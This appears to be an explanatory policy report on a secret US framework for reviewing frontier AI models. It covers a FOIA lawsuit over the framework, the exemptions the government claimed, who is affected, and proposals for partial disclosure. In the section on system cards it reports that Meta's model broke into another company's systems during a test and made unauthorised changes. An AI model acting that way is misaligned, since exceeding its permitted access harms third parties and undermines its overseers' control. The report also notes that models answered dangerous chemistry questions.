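These accounts agree, but the outlets may have spoken to the same few people. If the accounts are accurate, the missing definitions are a serious weakness. "State of the art" changes with every major release, so a developer planning a model for next spring could not tell from the text whether the government would consider it covered, and would have to ask. "National security risk" also sounds broader than the order's own threshold, which measures only hacking ability.

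### Twelve weeks from request to refusal

On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests for the framework's full text to ONCD, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) also covers records identifying the companies taking part in the framework and the legal authority for it, as well as the terms, participants and legal authority of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws.

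The group also asked the agencies to expedite the requests. FOIA allows this when the requester's main activity is disseminating information and the public urgently needs to know about something the government is doing. Agencies have ten days to decide, but none of the four granted the request in that time. El-Mallawany (2026), the group's counsel, described the replies to the court in *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany*. ONCD wrote that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". The science office said it could not accept a request sent as an attachment and asked her to paste the text into an email. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security had not acknowledged the requests by the end of August.

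On 1 September Protect Democracy sued all four agencies and asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that a judge can issue before deciding the case. It wanted them to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Judges seldom grant such injunctions in FOIA cases. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) cites several cases in which they did because the records would otherwise have come too late to be useful. In one, the records concerned the legal justification for warrantless wiretapping, and Congress was holding hearings on the programme. The group argued that its own request was just as urgent because Congress was about to decide whether to renew the 2015 law that GOLD EAGLE relies on, and new models were already going through the unpublished review.

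The first records, apparently from the science office, arrived within two weeks. Grey boxes covered nearly all of the text on the 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little legible except the names of two officials involved in the discussions: Michael Kratsios, who heads the office, and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer.

On 15 September the two sides filed a joint status report in which Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four categories:

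- the text of the framework
- records given to AI companies that disclose the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE
- documents identifying the trusted partners
- records identifying the legal authority for the framework and GOLD EAGLE.

The narrower request no longer asked which companies were taking part in either programme.

ONCD answered for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and was withholding every page, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It also said it could not reasonably separate and release any part of the records.

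The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the government refused despite an agreement it reached with Protect Democracy in September. The refusal did not necessarily break that agreement, because an agency can promise to process records by a certain date without promising to release them. In mid-September, El-Mallawany told Marcus she expected a deal on a production schedule.

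Some requesters wait much longer than 12 weeks, so the lawsuit probably shortened the wait. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier* reports that the Department of Education took an average of 171 days to answer a simple request in fiscal year 2025.

No court ruling on the refusal had come to light by early December. If Protect Democracy contests it, a judge could settle the matter by reading the sixty pages of records in private.

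### What the index gives away

A requester has to argue for the release of documents without having read them. To make that possible, a federal appeals court ruled in *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973 that an agency must list the records it is withholding, describe them and give the legal grounds for withholding each one. Lawyers call this list a Vaughn index. ONCD sent one with its October letter, and Bot Mutiny summarises the entries:

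| Record | Date in 2026 | Pages | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 31 July | 7 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | 24 May | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | 1, 3 and 4 |

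These brief descriptions reveal more than the 132 redacted pages did. The messages about trusted partners began five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were clearing organisations to use unreleased models before they had settled the rules for doing so. The dates fit what companies disclosed at the time. On 26 June, CNBC reported that OpenAI was limiting new models to trusted partners at the government's request. Fortune (2026) reported that the government worked closely with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 on 9 July. The last message, from mid-September, shows that officials were still clearing partners after the framework was complete.

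The government cites the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft predates the order President Trump signed by nine days. The agencies apparently found no later document that identifies a statute authorising either programme. The National Security Agency, whose director decides which models are covered, may have one, but it is not a defendant and did not have to search its files.

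The index also lists no terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Companies may have joined without written terms, or the agencies may have searched in the wrong places.

### Exemption 1: national security

Exemption 1 protects information that officials have properly classified under an executive order in the interest of national defence or foreign policy. The agencies claim it for the framework and for the messages about trusted partners.

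Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, allows information to be classified only if it falls into a listed category, such as the vulnerabilities of systems important to national security. An official with the power to classify must also find that disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to describe the damage. Judges rarely overrule such findings and usually accept an agency's sworn explanation if it is logical and plausible.

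According to the October letter, disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". That wording matches neither the 2009 order's standard for secret information, "serious damage", nor its standard for top secret, "exceptionally grave damage". The agencies will probably have to be more exact in court.

They have a reasonable argument for keeping the framework unpublished. It may describe where a powerful model is stored during its 30-day review and how the government guards it, which would help a spy steal the weights. Hackers could use a list of trusted partners to find organisations with an advanced hacking tool on their systems.

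But a White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified, and Protect Democracy drafted its complaint on that understanding. The August remark can be reconciled with the October letter in several ways.

The official may have been wrong or speaking imprecisely. An anonymous remark to a reporter would not bind the government anyway. Courts treat an earlier disclosure as waiving Exemption 1 only if it was official and revealed the same specific information the requester wants. Telling Axios that a document is unclassified does not reveal its contents.

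Officials may also have classified the framework after August. The 2009 order lets them classify a document even after someone has requested it under FOIA, but they must decide document by document. The head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official must take part personally or direct the decision. The order bars them from classifying information to hide a violation of law, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition. If they classified the framework after 7 August, the judge would therefore want to know who made the decision and what had changed.

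A third possibility is that only some passages are classified, such as any that refer to the secret threshold. That would be the most ordinary explanation, but it would not justify withholding all seven pages, because agencies must release whatever they can reasonably separate. Officials can also classify a collection of unclassified facts if the combination reveals something new and damaging. This explanation is more plausible for a list of every trusted partner than for a set of procedures.

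The companies' involvement is the biggest problem for the government. People may see classified information only if they have a clearance, have signed a non-disclosure agreement and need to know it. If company staff without clearances read the framework on 4 August, either officials broke their own rules or the document was not classified at the time. The government could answer that everyone in the room had a clearance, or that the companies saw a different version. The partner messages raise a similar problem because most were emails. Officials may not send classified information over ordinary email, so the agencies would have to show that they used a secure network or classified the messages later.

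On the public evidence, Exemption 1 is plausible for parts of these records and weak as a reason to withhold the whole framework.

### Exemption 3: the 2015 cybersecurity law

Exemption 3 lets an agency withhold what another statute requires it to keep secret. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or refer to particular types of information to be withheld. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also expressly cite this part of FOIA.

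The agencies rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to withhold the framework and the partner messages. The act clearly qualifies as a withholding statute because it requires agencies to withhold, "without discretion", any "cyber threat indicator" or "defensive measure" shared with the federal government under the act. A threat indicator is information that describes or identifies something like a software flaw or a method of attack. A defensive measure is a technique, procedure or other step that detects, prevents or reduces a threat to a computer system.

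The main question is whether these records contain any such information. The government can argue that "procedure" is broad and that companies described their security arrangements when they commented on the framework. It can also argue that trusted partners receive a model early to find and fix flaws in their systems, which would make choosing them part of a cyber defence.

The counterargument is that Congress wanted to protect information companies give the government, but the framework came from the government. Neither a rule about when to submit a model nor a customer's name describes an attack or stops one. If the framework quotes a company's security measures, the agencies could remove those lines and release the rest. This looks like the weakest of the four exemptions for most of the material. But a judge who found that a passage qualified could not order its release, however strong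 the public interest.

A lapse of the act on 30 September would not have removed this ground for secrecy. The act continues to protect information that companies shared while it was in force, and all 30 records date from before that day.

### Exemption 4: confidential business information

The agencies claim Exemption 4 only for the 28 messages about trusted partners. The exemption covers trade secrets and any privileged or confidential commercial or financial information that the government obtained from a person or company. The Supreme Court held in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019) that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Since 2016, an agency has also had to show that it reasonably foresees harm from disclosure, unless another law forbids the release.

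According to the index, the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that AI companies submitted to ONCD for national security purposes. This is a strong argument for withholding the names, because companies usually keep customer lists private and a rival could use one to approach the most valuable buyers. A bank may also not want competitors to know which AI company it depends on.

But the messages went from the government to the AI companies and identified the organisations that officials had cleared. If a company submits 200 customers and officials approve 40, the list of 40 reflects a government decision. Courts distinguish information that a company supplied from information that officials produced. The government might therefore have to release the criteria, the number of approvals and the standard wording while keeping the names secret. Any partner that has announced its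 early access would also have trouble claiming that its name is confidential.

The government has a good case for withholding most of the partners' names, but a poor case for withholding all 46 pages. Releasing the number of partners cleared for each model would show whether early access went to five organisations or five hundred, without naming any of them. Protect Democracy also wants to know whether the partners include any foreign governments, which the agencies might be able to answer without naming the countries.

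### Exemption 5: internal deliberation and legal advice

Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. The agencies invoke three privileges under it:

- The deliberative process privilege protects opinions and drafts that officials wrote before settling on a policy.
- The attorney-client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice and the answers to them.
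- The presidential communications privilege protects documents that the president or close White House advisers wrote or received while making presidential decisions. It can cover final documents as well as drafts.

The government can easily defend withholding the draft executive order of 24 May, because it is a draft of a presidential decision, came before that decision, and contains discussions with the office that gives the executive branch legal advice. In 2014 a federal appeals court in Washington let the Justice Department withhold a finished opinion from the same office about the FBI's powers, because the opinion was advice that the FBI had not adopted as policy. Protect Democracy could argue that the government now relies on the draft as the legal basis for a working programme. That may not be enough, because courts generally require an agency to adopt a document's reasoning, not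 just act consistently with it.

The framework is much harder to describe as part of a discussion about what the policy should be, because by the White House's own account it was complete by 1 August. The agencies could reply that it is still evolving and that officials were discussing next steps with industry. In 2021 the Supreme Court let wildlife agencies withhold draft opinions that turned out to be their last word, because the agencies had not treated them as final. But those agencies had not announced that the drafts were complete and then briefed companies on them.

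Sharing the framework with companies also complicates the case for withholding it under Exemption 5. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption did not cover papers that Indian tribes had exchanged with the Interior Department, because the tribes were pursuing their own interests in water and could not count as part of the agency. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic likewise have an interest in the rules for reviewing their products. That does not settle whether the exemption applies, because the withheld document may differ from the one the companies saw.

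Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate request for the framework. He told Mitchell that ONCD and the other agencies have no executive privilege and that final decisions like this are "textbook public records". His claim about privilege is too strong, since a presidential communication can remain protected in an agency's files. He is better supported on final decisions, because courts have long held that Exemption 5 does not protect an agency's "secret law", meaning rules it applies but keeps from the public.

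The closest precedent may be *Center for Effective Government v. State Department*, a 2013 case about an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid. The government claimed the presidential communications privilege, but a district judge in Washington ordered the directive's release because officials had distributed it widely and were using it to guide policy. She warned against governing by secret law. Another district judge would not have to follow her decision, and the government could argue that the AI framework is different because it is voluntary and therefore arguably not law.

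That argument is weaker because the framework can affect people who never agreed to it. According to the index, officials decided which organisations could use a covered model before its release, so an organisation they turned down would be affected whether or not the developer had volunteered. None of the three privileges gives the government a convincing reason to withhold the whole framework, though the draft order will probably stay secret.

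### The argument over secret rules

Members of Congress asked about the rules before Protect Democracy did. In a letter dated 3 August, five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials, including Cairncross and Kratsios. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Gillibrand, Schiff, And Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) describes the letter as a response to the administration's handling of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

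The senators accepted that the security concerns might be real but objected to standards that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable" (CyberScoop). They reminded the officials that agencies using powers delegated by Congress, such as export controls, have to keep Congress informed. They also argued that secrecy could help China, because customers may respond to unexplained restrictions on American models by turning to Chinese ones that seem cheaper and more predictable (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The senators noted that one Chinese AI developer's share price nearly doubled while Anthropic's models were under export controls, but this is weak evidence because many other things affect share prices. They wanted a public framework set out in statute and asked for a reply within 30 days (MeriTalk).

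On 9 September more than two dozen organisations, led by the advocacy groups Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, sent President Trump a letter asking him to release the framework. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the signatories included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which favour free markets, and the consumer groups Public Citizen and Free Press. These groups disagree about how much the government should regulate AI. The letter, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), asks for both the framework's text and an open process for developing it. It argues that secrecy would reduce public trust in the government and entrench the largest companies, while leaving open-source developers uninformed about the framework.

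A day later CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the framework. Gold's *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (2026) reported that in October two Democratic senators asked how much the industry had influenced it. The question is fair, because three of the companies that the rules would affect most had edited a draft that the public could not see. Their edits may have been sensible corrections, but nobody outside the process can check.

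The administration has not published a full explanation for keeping the framework secret. Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy, that it protects national security and that the document is still evolving. Axios notes that the executive order does not require publication, but this does not explain why the White House chose not to publish.

Security is a stronger reason to withhold the tests than to withhold the rules. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation, told Mitchell that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". That may go slightly too far, since the programme includes instructions for guarding a model's weights, which could help a thief. But it is hard to see the danger in publishing how a developer applies, which officials take part, how long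 each step takes or how an organisation becomes a trusted partner.

Publication is arguably more important because the framework is voluntary. Semafor reports that some in the industry feared that companies left out of the briefings would not volunteer, because they knew too little about what they would be agreeing to. A small developer deciding whether to hand over its most valuable model would want to know who could use it, what they could do with it and when it would be returned. The executive order directs officials to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property in the framework, so some of the answers are probably in its seven pages.

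The rules may change, but they should still be published and labeled as provisional. Agencies regularly publish drafts and revise them after people comment. CAISI did so in November with its draft guidance on measuring uplift, while the framework for reviewing the same companies' models remained secret.

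## What the public, researchers and affected communities lose, and what they still have

The White House has kept its framework for reviewing frontier models secret, and NIST lists no CAISI report devoted to an American model since December 2024. Some effects have already happened, while others are predicted, mostly by people who want the framework released.

Much of the testimony comes from declarations, signed statements that Protect Democracy gathered in late August 2026 to persuade a judge to speed up its FOIA requests. The outside witnesses are a state senator, an editor, two investors and the head of a software company. They wrote under penalty of perjury, and at least four of them state that nobody paid them. But Protect Democracy is a party to the case and chose witnesses who would help its side, and the government's lawyers do not appear to have cross-examined any of them. The witnesses'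 accounts of their own experience deserve more weight than their predictions.

### The public and legislators

In December 2024, anyone considering OpenAI's o1 could read a long government report on its test results. A buyer considering a leading American model today usually can't learn from the US government whether officials reviewed it before release, what they found, or whether the developer changed anything afterwards. Americans have lost evidence they could use to form their own view of a model. They never had an official explanation of why a model was fit to go on sale, because the 2024 reports contained no verdict on release.

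Decisions to restrict a model are just as hard to check. *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock* (2026) describes the day in June when the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5. Rothrock, who runs Legion LegalTech, which makes AI software for litigators, says the capability that reportedly worried officials was still available in OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which the directive did not restrict. Officials did not publish a reason for treating the two models differently, though they may have had a good one.

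The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) points out that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides whether a model meets it. A mistake in the standard could therefore go uncorrected for a long time. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, says the public cannot judge the quality or relevance of the benchmarks used in the tests.

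A Semafor columnist suggests a less sinister explanation, that the government has not yet worked out much it could hide. This is plausible, since the framework is only seven pages long and reportedly leaves its main terms undefined. If so, people still need to know that, because customers who assume officials have thoroughly vetted a model may trust it too much.

In *Declaration of Senator Josh Becker* (2026), a California state senator says state legislators could not decide whether to follow the federal approach or depart from it, because none of them could read it. He describes SB 813, a bill to create a commission that would designate independent organisations to set safety standards for AI. Developers could choose whether to seek certification. The standards might cover cybersecurity and how far models can act on their own, which the federal review may also cover. Becker says legislators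 risked passing a law that federal officials would later say conflicted with federal policy. He also could not fully answer constituents who asked whether another shutdown like June's could happen.

Becker does not name any provision that legislators dropped or rewrote because of the secrecy. Protect Democracy filed his declaration on 1 September, the day after California's deadline for legislators to pass most bills in an even-numbered year. The framework could still have helped officials carry out a new law, or legislators amend one later, but it might have helped only partly, since the order classifies the tests separately and Protect Democracy did not ask for them. A senator with all seven pages might know when developers hand over a model but not what standard it has to meet.

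Becker's account of how SB 813 developed is more persuasive. Consumer advocates opposed an early provision that tied certification to legal liability. Legislators removed it in public, and the advocates dropped their opposition. The companies' edits to the federal framework, by contrast, are still secret.

Opinion surveys suggest that most Americans want more openness. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll of 1,690 adults, in which 89% supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. Support was almost the same among Democrats (90%) and Republicans (88%). The poll also found that 89% wanted independent experts to review such systems before release. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) also reports that a large majority supported making companies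 meet independent safety benchmarks.

These figures are weaker evidence of what people think about government secrecy, because the Verasight question was about companies' own test results and did not mention any risk to security. People might answer differently if told that officials considered a finding dangerous. Many also have no firm view on who should judge a model's safety. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to decide if a model was safe, 56% said they did not know enough to answer, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people most trust experts independent of both government and the industry to regulate AI.

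### Researchers and independent evaluators

Researchers can run their own tests on a model once it is on sale, but they seldom get early access to versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, as CAISI does. CAISI's published scores gave them a baseline from a tester with that access. Suppose a university team finds that a model solves 30% of a set of hacking tasks. If a government tester had published 45% on the same tasks, along with its settings, the team would know to check its own setup. Without that figure, the team may report that the model is less capable than it is.

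Published evaluations also let readers check what companies say about their own products. When CAISI and DeepSeek disagreed about how far V4 Pro trailed the most capable American models, readers could see both estimates and ask why they differed. CAISI has published no similar check on a leading American developer's claims since 2024.

Outsiders often struggle to check companies' claims about their AI models. *From Claim to Check*, a study presented at a machine-learning conference, examined 61 claims that 12 developers had made in public documents. It could directly verify 21% of them using only the information released with each claim. For the rest, the wording was often ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test, or outsiders lacked access to something they needed. The sample was small and the study used its own scoring system, so another team might get a different percentage.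 But a government tester with access to the model could solve at least the access problem.

No researcher seems to have publicly described a project that the halt ended or changed, so this loss is mostly inferred from what CAISI used to publish. Two of Protect Democracy's witnesses do related work, but neither is a researcher.

Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a non-profit news site. In *Declaration of Justin Hendrix* (2026), he says his reporters cannot compare officials' statements with the text of the framework or tell readers which companies take part. They also wanted to investigate whether access to the framework and other unpublished details of the order had favoured government insiders or benefactors, but could not, and he does not allege that it had. This is a documented effect on journalism, although reporters at other outlets learned a fair amount about the framework from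 anonymous sources.

Hendrix attached several of his site's articles to the declaration. In one, Merve Hickok argues that even cybersecurity staff at companies that run critical infrastructure will not know how models score on the classified tests, although they have to defend against attackers who use those models. In another, Jake Taylor, who was responsible for setting up CAISI, argues that the government should build public, standardised testing tools, and that their benefit outweighs the risk of helping adversaries.

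Griff Bohm is a partner at Juniper Ventures, which invests in companies that test AI systems or certify that they meet a standard. According to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), he said investors can estimate the cost of a burdensome rule but not of a rule whose contents they can't know. A start-up that designs its tests around a guess at the federal requirements may have to redo the work when the actual requirements come out. This prediction is reasonable, but Bohm's firm would benefit from a public standard because its companies could sell products for meeting it. The memorandum does not quote him naming a company that failed or lost funding.

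### Smaller developers and businesses

Rothrock gives the clearest account of actual harm. Legion lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June without notice, while two engineers were using it and Rothrock had four large projects under way. Access returned 18 days later. Legion had not yet launched anything that depended on the model, so its customers were unaffected.

Officials finished the secret framework a month after the models came back, so it did not cause this. The Commerce Department had used its export-control powers, and publishing the framework might not reveal when the department would use them again. Rothrock says he now has to consider taking engineers off product work to build backups that use other companies' models. All of Legion's software developers except him are based in Canada, and the June directive barred all foreign nationals. He does not know whether the framework has a similar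 rule.

Tom Chavez, who founds and funds AI companies, says in *Declaration of Tom Chavez* (2026) that the secrecy has severely hindered one of his firm's products, which sends each task to whichever frontier model suits it best. He predicts that investors will avoid new companies if only established ones know the rules. But he also says his firm was about to finance two new AI companies and form a third, so the uncertainty had evidently not stopped those plans, though it may have made them riskier.

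Unequal access to information is better documented than its effect on investment. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia all attended the White House meeting in August. One source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials went through the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out of these conversations. A large company that knows the procedure can plan a launch around a 30-day review, while a small one has to guess whether the review would apply to its model at all.

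Early access is unequal too. In June the government let some customers back onto Mythos 5, reportedly about 100 organisations. Rothrock does not know whether Legion's competitors were among them, how officials chose them, or how to apply. A competitor with a few weeks' head start on a much better model could finish a product first. Some of this inequality is deliberate, because early access is meant to let hospitals, banks and others fix their systems before attackers can use the model. Keeping the selection criteria from companies that might qualify is harder to justify.

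Not every part of the arrangement favours large companies. The framework reportedly applies only to closed models, so the leading developers face the delay and the restrictions on staff access, while developers of open-weight models avoid both. Nolan notes that this could help companies trying to catch up. But these companies worry that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval, and some are unsure whether they could submit an open model for review. Whether the framework helps or hurts them overall will depend partly on what developers may tell customers about a completed review, and those terms are not public.

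### People harmed by AI systems

The benchmark in Executive Order 14409 measures hacking ability, and CAISI's national security work also covers biological and chemical weapons. These tests can protect anyone who depends on a hospital or a power grid. They do not measure whether a model discriminates against job applicants, wrongly denies someone benefits, or harms a child who confides in it. Britain's institute has similar limits. When the government renamed it in February 2025, it said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

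Three well-known cases show what such a review would miss.

- **Michigan's unemployment system.** Between 2013 and 2015, an automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of people of fraud.
- **Robert Williams.** In January 2020, Detroit police arrested him for a theft he had not committed, after face-recognition software wrongly matched him to an image from a shop's camera.
- **Adam Raine.** In August 2025, the parents of this 16-year-old, who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged him.

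No frontier review, published or secret, would have covered Michigan's system or the Detroit software, because neither was a frontier model. The Raine case is a better test because it involved a leading general-purpose chatbot. But a full public report on how well that chatbot could hack or help with a weapon would not have shown Raine's parents how it responded to a suicidal teenager over months of conversation.

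People with complaints like these have therefore lost less from the halt itself than researchers have, because CAISI's reports did not cover these harms before it. But they are worse off as officials put more of their effort into closed security reviews, because the people who can suggest what to test are then mostly officials and developers. Harmed children's accounts already reach the public only through others, such as journalists, and a closed federal review gives these children no better way to be heard.

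California's reporting portal is open to the public, but the state's definitions exclude most of these harms. An applicant who loses a job offer because of a biased model can file a report, but the loss does not count as a critical safety incident. Public inventories of government AI are more relevant to people dealing with an agency, although they do not cover private employers or chatbots.

Some groups that represent people at risk have asked to see the framework. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, and the National Association of Voice Actors both signed the September letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation. Their signatures show they want a say in the review, though the framework may contain little about housing or voice cloning.

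### What is still available

Several other sources cover parts of what CAISI used to publish. They serve different purposes, and some depend more than others on companies' goodwill.

| Source | Purposes it serves best | Where it depends on company goodwill |
|---|---|---|
| System cards | Helping users choose; learning from failures | Companies decide how much detail to give, though California requires large developers to publish some results |
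| Outside evaluators | Checking methods; learning from failures | Access, the questions they may ask, and often what they may publish |
| UK AISI | Learning from failures; checking company claims; some help in choosing | Access to unreleased models |
| State reporting laws | Holding companies to account, mostly through officials | Companies judge whether an incident qualifies |
| NIST's new platform | Checking performance on narrow tasks | Developers volunteer their models |
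| Press and courts | Holding companies and officials to account; remedies | Little, but someone has to discover the harm first |

System cards are the easiest replacement to find and often contain more than the government ever published about a model. Their main weakness is that the company designs the tests, runs many of them and writes up the results. A system card also can't include what the company learns after publishing it. In August 2026, for example, Meta became the third major AI lab to disclose that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test, according to Nolan, who cites The Information. The model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also made unauthorised changes to those systems. Irregular, a contractor, had set up the test incorrectly and given the model internet access.

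Outside evaluators can correct a company's account, as METR did when it disagreed with OpenAI about what the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do. But evaluators have difficulty getting access. A pilot by AVERI, an auditing organisation founded in January 2026, addresses part of this problem. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that Google could not see the evaluator's test questions in the pilot, so it could not train a model to pass them. This makes the results more trustworthy, but Google still had to agree to take part.

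From January 2028, Illinois will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research. This will help hold companies to account, and it depends much less on their goodwill than METR's visit to OpenAI did. However, the audits check whether a company has followed the rules, so a developer could pass while releasing a model that is very good at hacking. The public will also see only summaries, and not for another year.

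UK AISI's reports are the closest substitute for CAISI's old ones. The institute tests unreleased American models, names them and publishes some of its findings for free. But it can't require American companies to submit models, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September without submitting it. If more developers do the same, readers will lose detailed findings about leading American models from the only government institute that has recently published them.

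NIST launched a public testing programme in July 2026, less than two months after officials reportedly halted CAISI's reports. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* (NIST, 2026) explains that researchers can have a model tested in a closed environment on data it has not seen. The programme supplies common data, metrics and scoring, so different teams' results should be comparable.

Even if NIST publishes every score, the programme will fill little of the gap that CAISI left. NIST describes it as a test of performance, although Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes it as focused on safety analysis. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. The results may be very useful to a scientist choosing a model to read genomic images, but they will not show whether a chatbot can plan a cyberattack or how easily someone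 can get past its safeguards. Another part of NIST runs the programme, and developers volunteer for it.

It could become more useful to affected communities if NIST chose different tasks. In 2019 the agency published a study of face-recognition software that named the developers and compared error rates across demographic groups. Many of the programs were far more likely to mistake two different people for the same person if the people were Black or Asian than if they were white. NIST therefore knows how to measure discrimination, but none of the first three tasks appears to do so.

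People seeking a remedy still rely mostly on journalists and the courts. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over records it would not otherwise publish, and a judge can award compensation, which no evaluator can do. But a case can end before anyone learns much. Legion sued the government on 23 June to get Fable 5 back. A week later the government withdrew the directive restricting the model, Legion dropped the case, and officials never had to explain the restriction in court.

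## Proposals to publish part of the findings and protect the rest

Few critics of the secret federal review want officials to publish everything. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londoño (2026) accepts in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* that evaluations should not contain information that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. By late 2026, several proposals existed for protecting such details and publishing the rest. They differ mainly in who decides what to withhold and whether anyone else can check that decision.

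### Public rules, secret test questions

Londoño would publish an evaluation's criteria and the definitions of terms such as "covered model", and restrict only the dangerous details. Otherwise, he argues, people may suspect that a model passed or failed because of its maker's political connections. The evaluator would decide which test questions to withhold, and readers could check whether the published result fits the published criteria and definitions.

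Scale AI, a CAISI partner, already works roughly this way. In October 2026 it released DualChem, a chemistry benchmark it had developed with the centre. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), it has 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 frontier models. They typically answered around half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Scale keeps the test data private, so the public learned of a weakness in many models' safeguards without learning how to make a weapon.

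The main risk is that the questions are bad and no outsider can tell. Scale also hopes to build more such tests for the government, so it has an interest in this one looking useful. Letting a few independent chemists inspect a sample of the questions would be an easy way to check their quality.

### METR's redacted report on Anthropic

A redacted report at least lets readers see that something is missing, and ideally gives a reason for each cut. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, shows how much can depend on the terms. METR staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

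Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public, and it cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It said the cuts removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could not overrule the cuts, but it could tell readers that Anthropic had made them and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

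Readers could still conclude a fair amount from the published evidence. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main published support is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number, much like CAISI's overall score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gave 1.4. A reader who puts no weight on METR's judgement can therefore accept that progress has probably sped up, but not that its pace has doubled.

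Readers have to take more on trust about what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. It also observed no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A government deciding whether to intervene would probably want to read that analysis first.

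METR's access also let it compare two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and did not reveal how close that judgment was. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

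Ajeya Cotra of METR had argued for a higher standard of openness that September in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that outside scientists can form their own views and tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones. She also wants AI companies to learn safety methods from one another's published evidence, but Anthropic worries that competitors would learn how to develop AI faster.

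Cotra and Anthropic could both be right, but about different kinds of evidence. An account of how a company monitors its AI agents would mostly help others monitor theirs safely, while a rival could use figures on its training runs mostly to catch up. A redaction policy could allow the first to be published and protect the second, but someone other than Anthropic would have to apply it, because Anthropic benefits commercially from keeping both secret.

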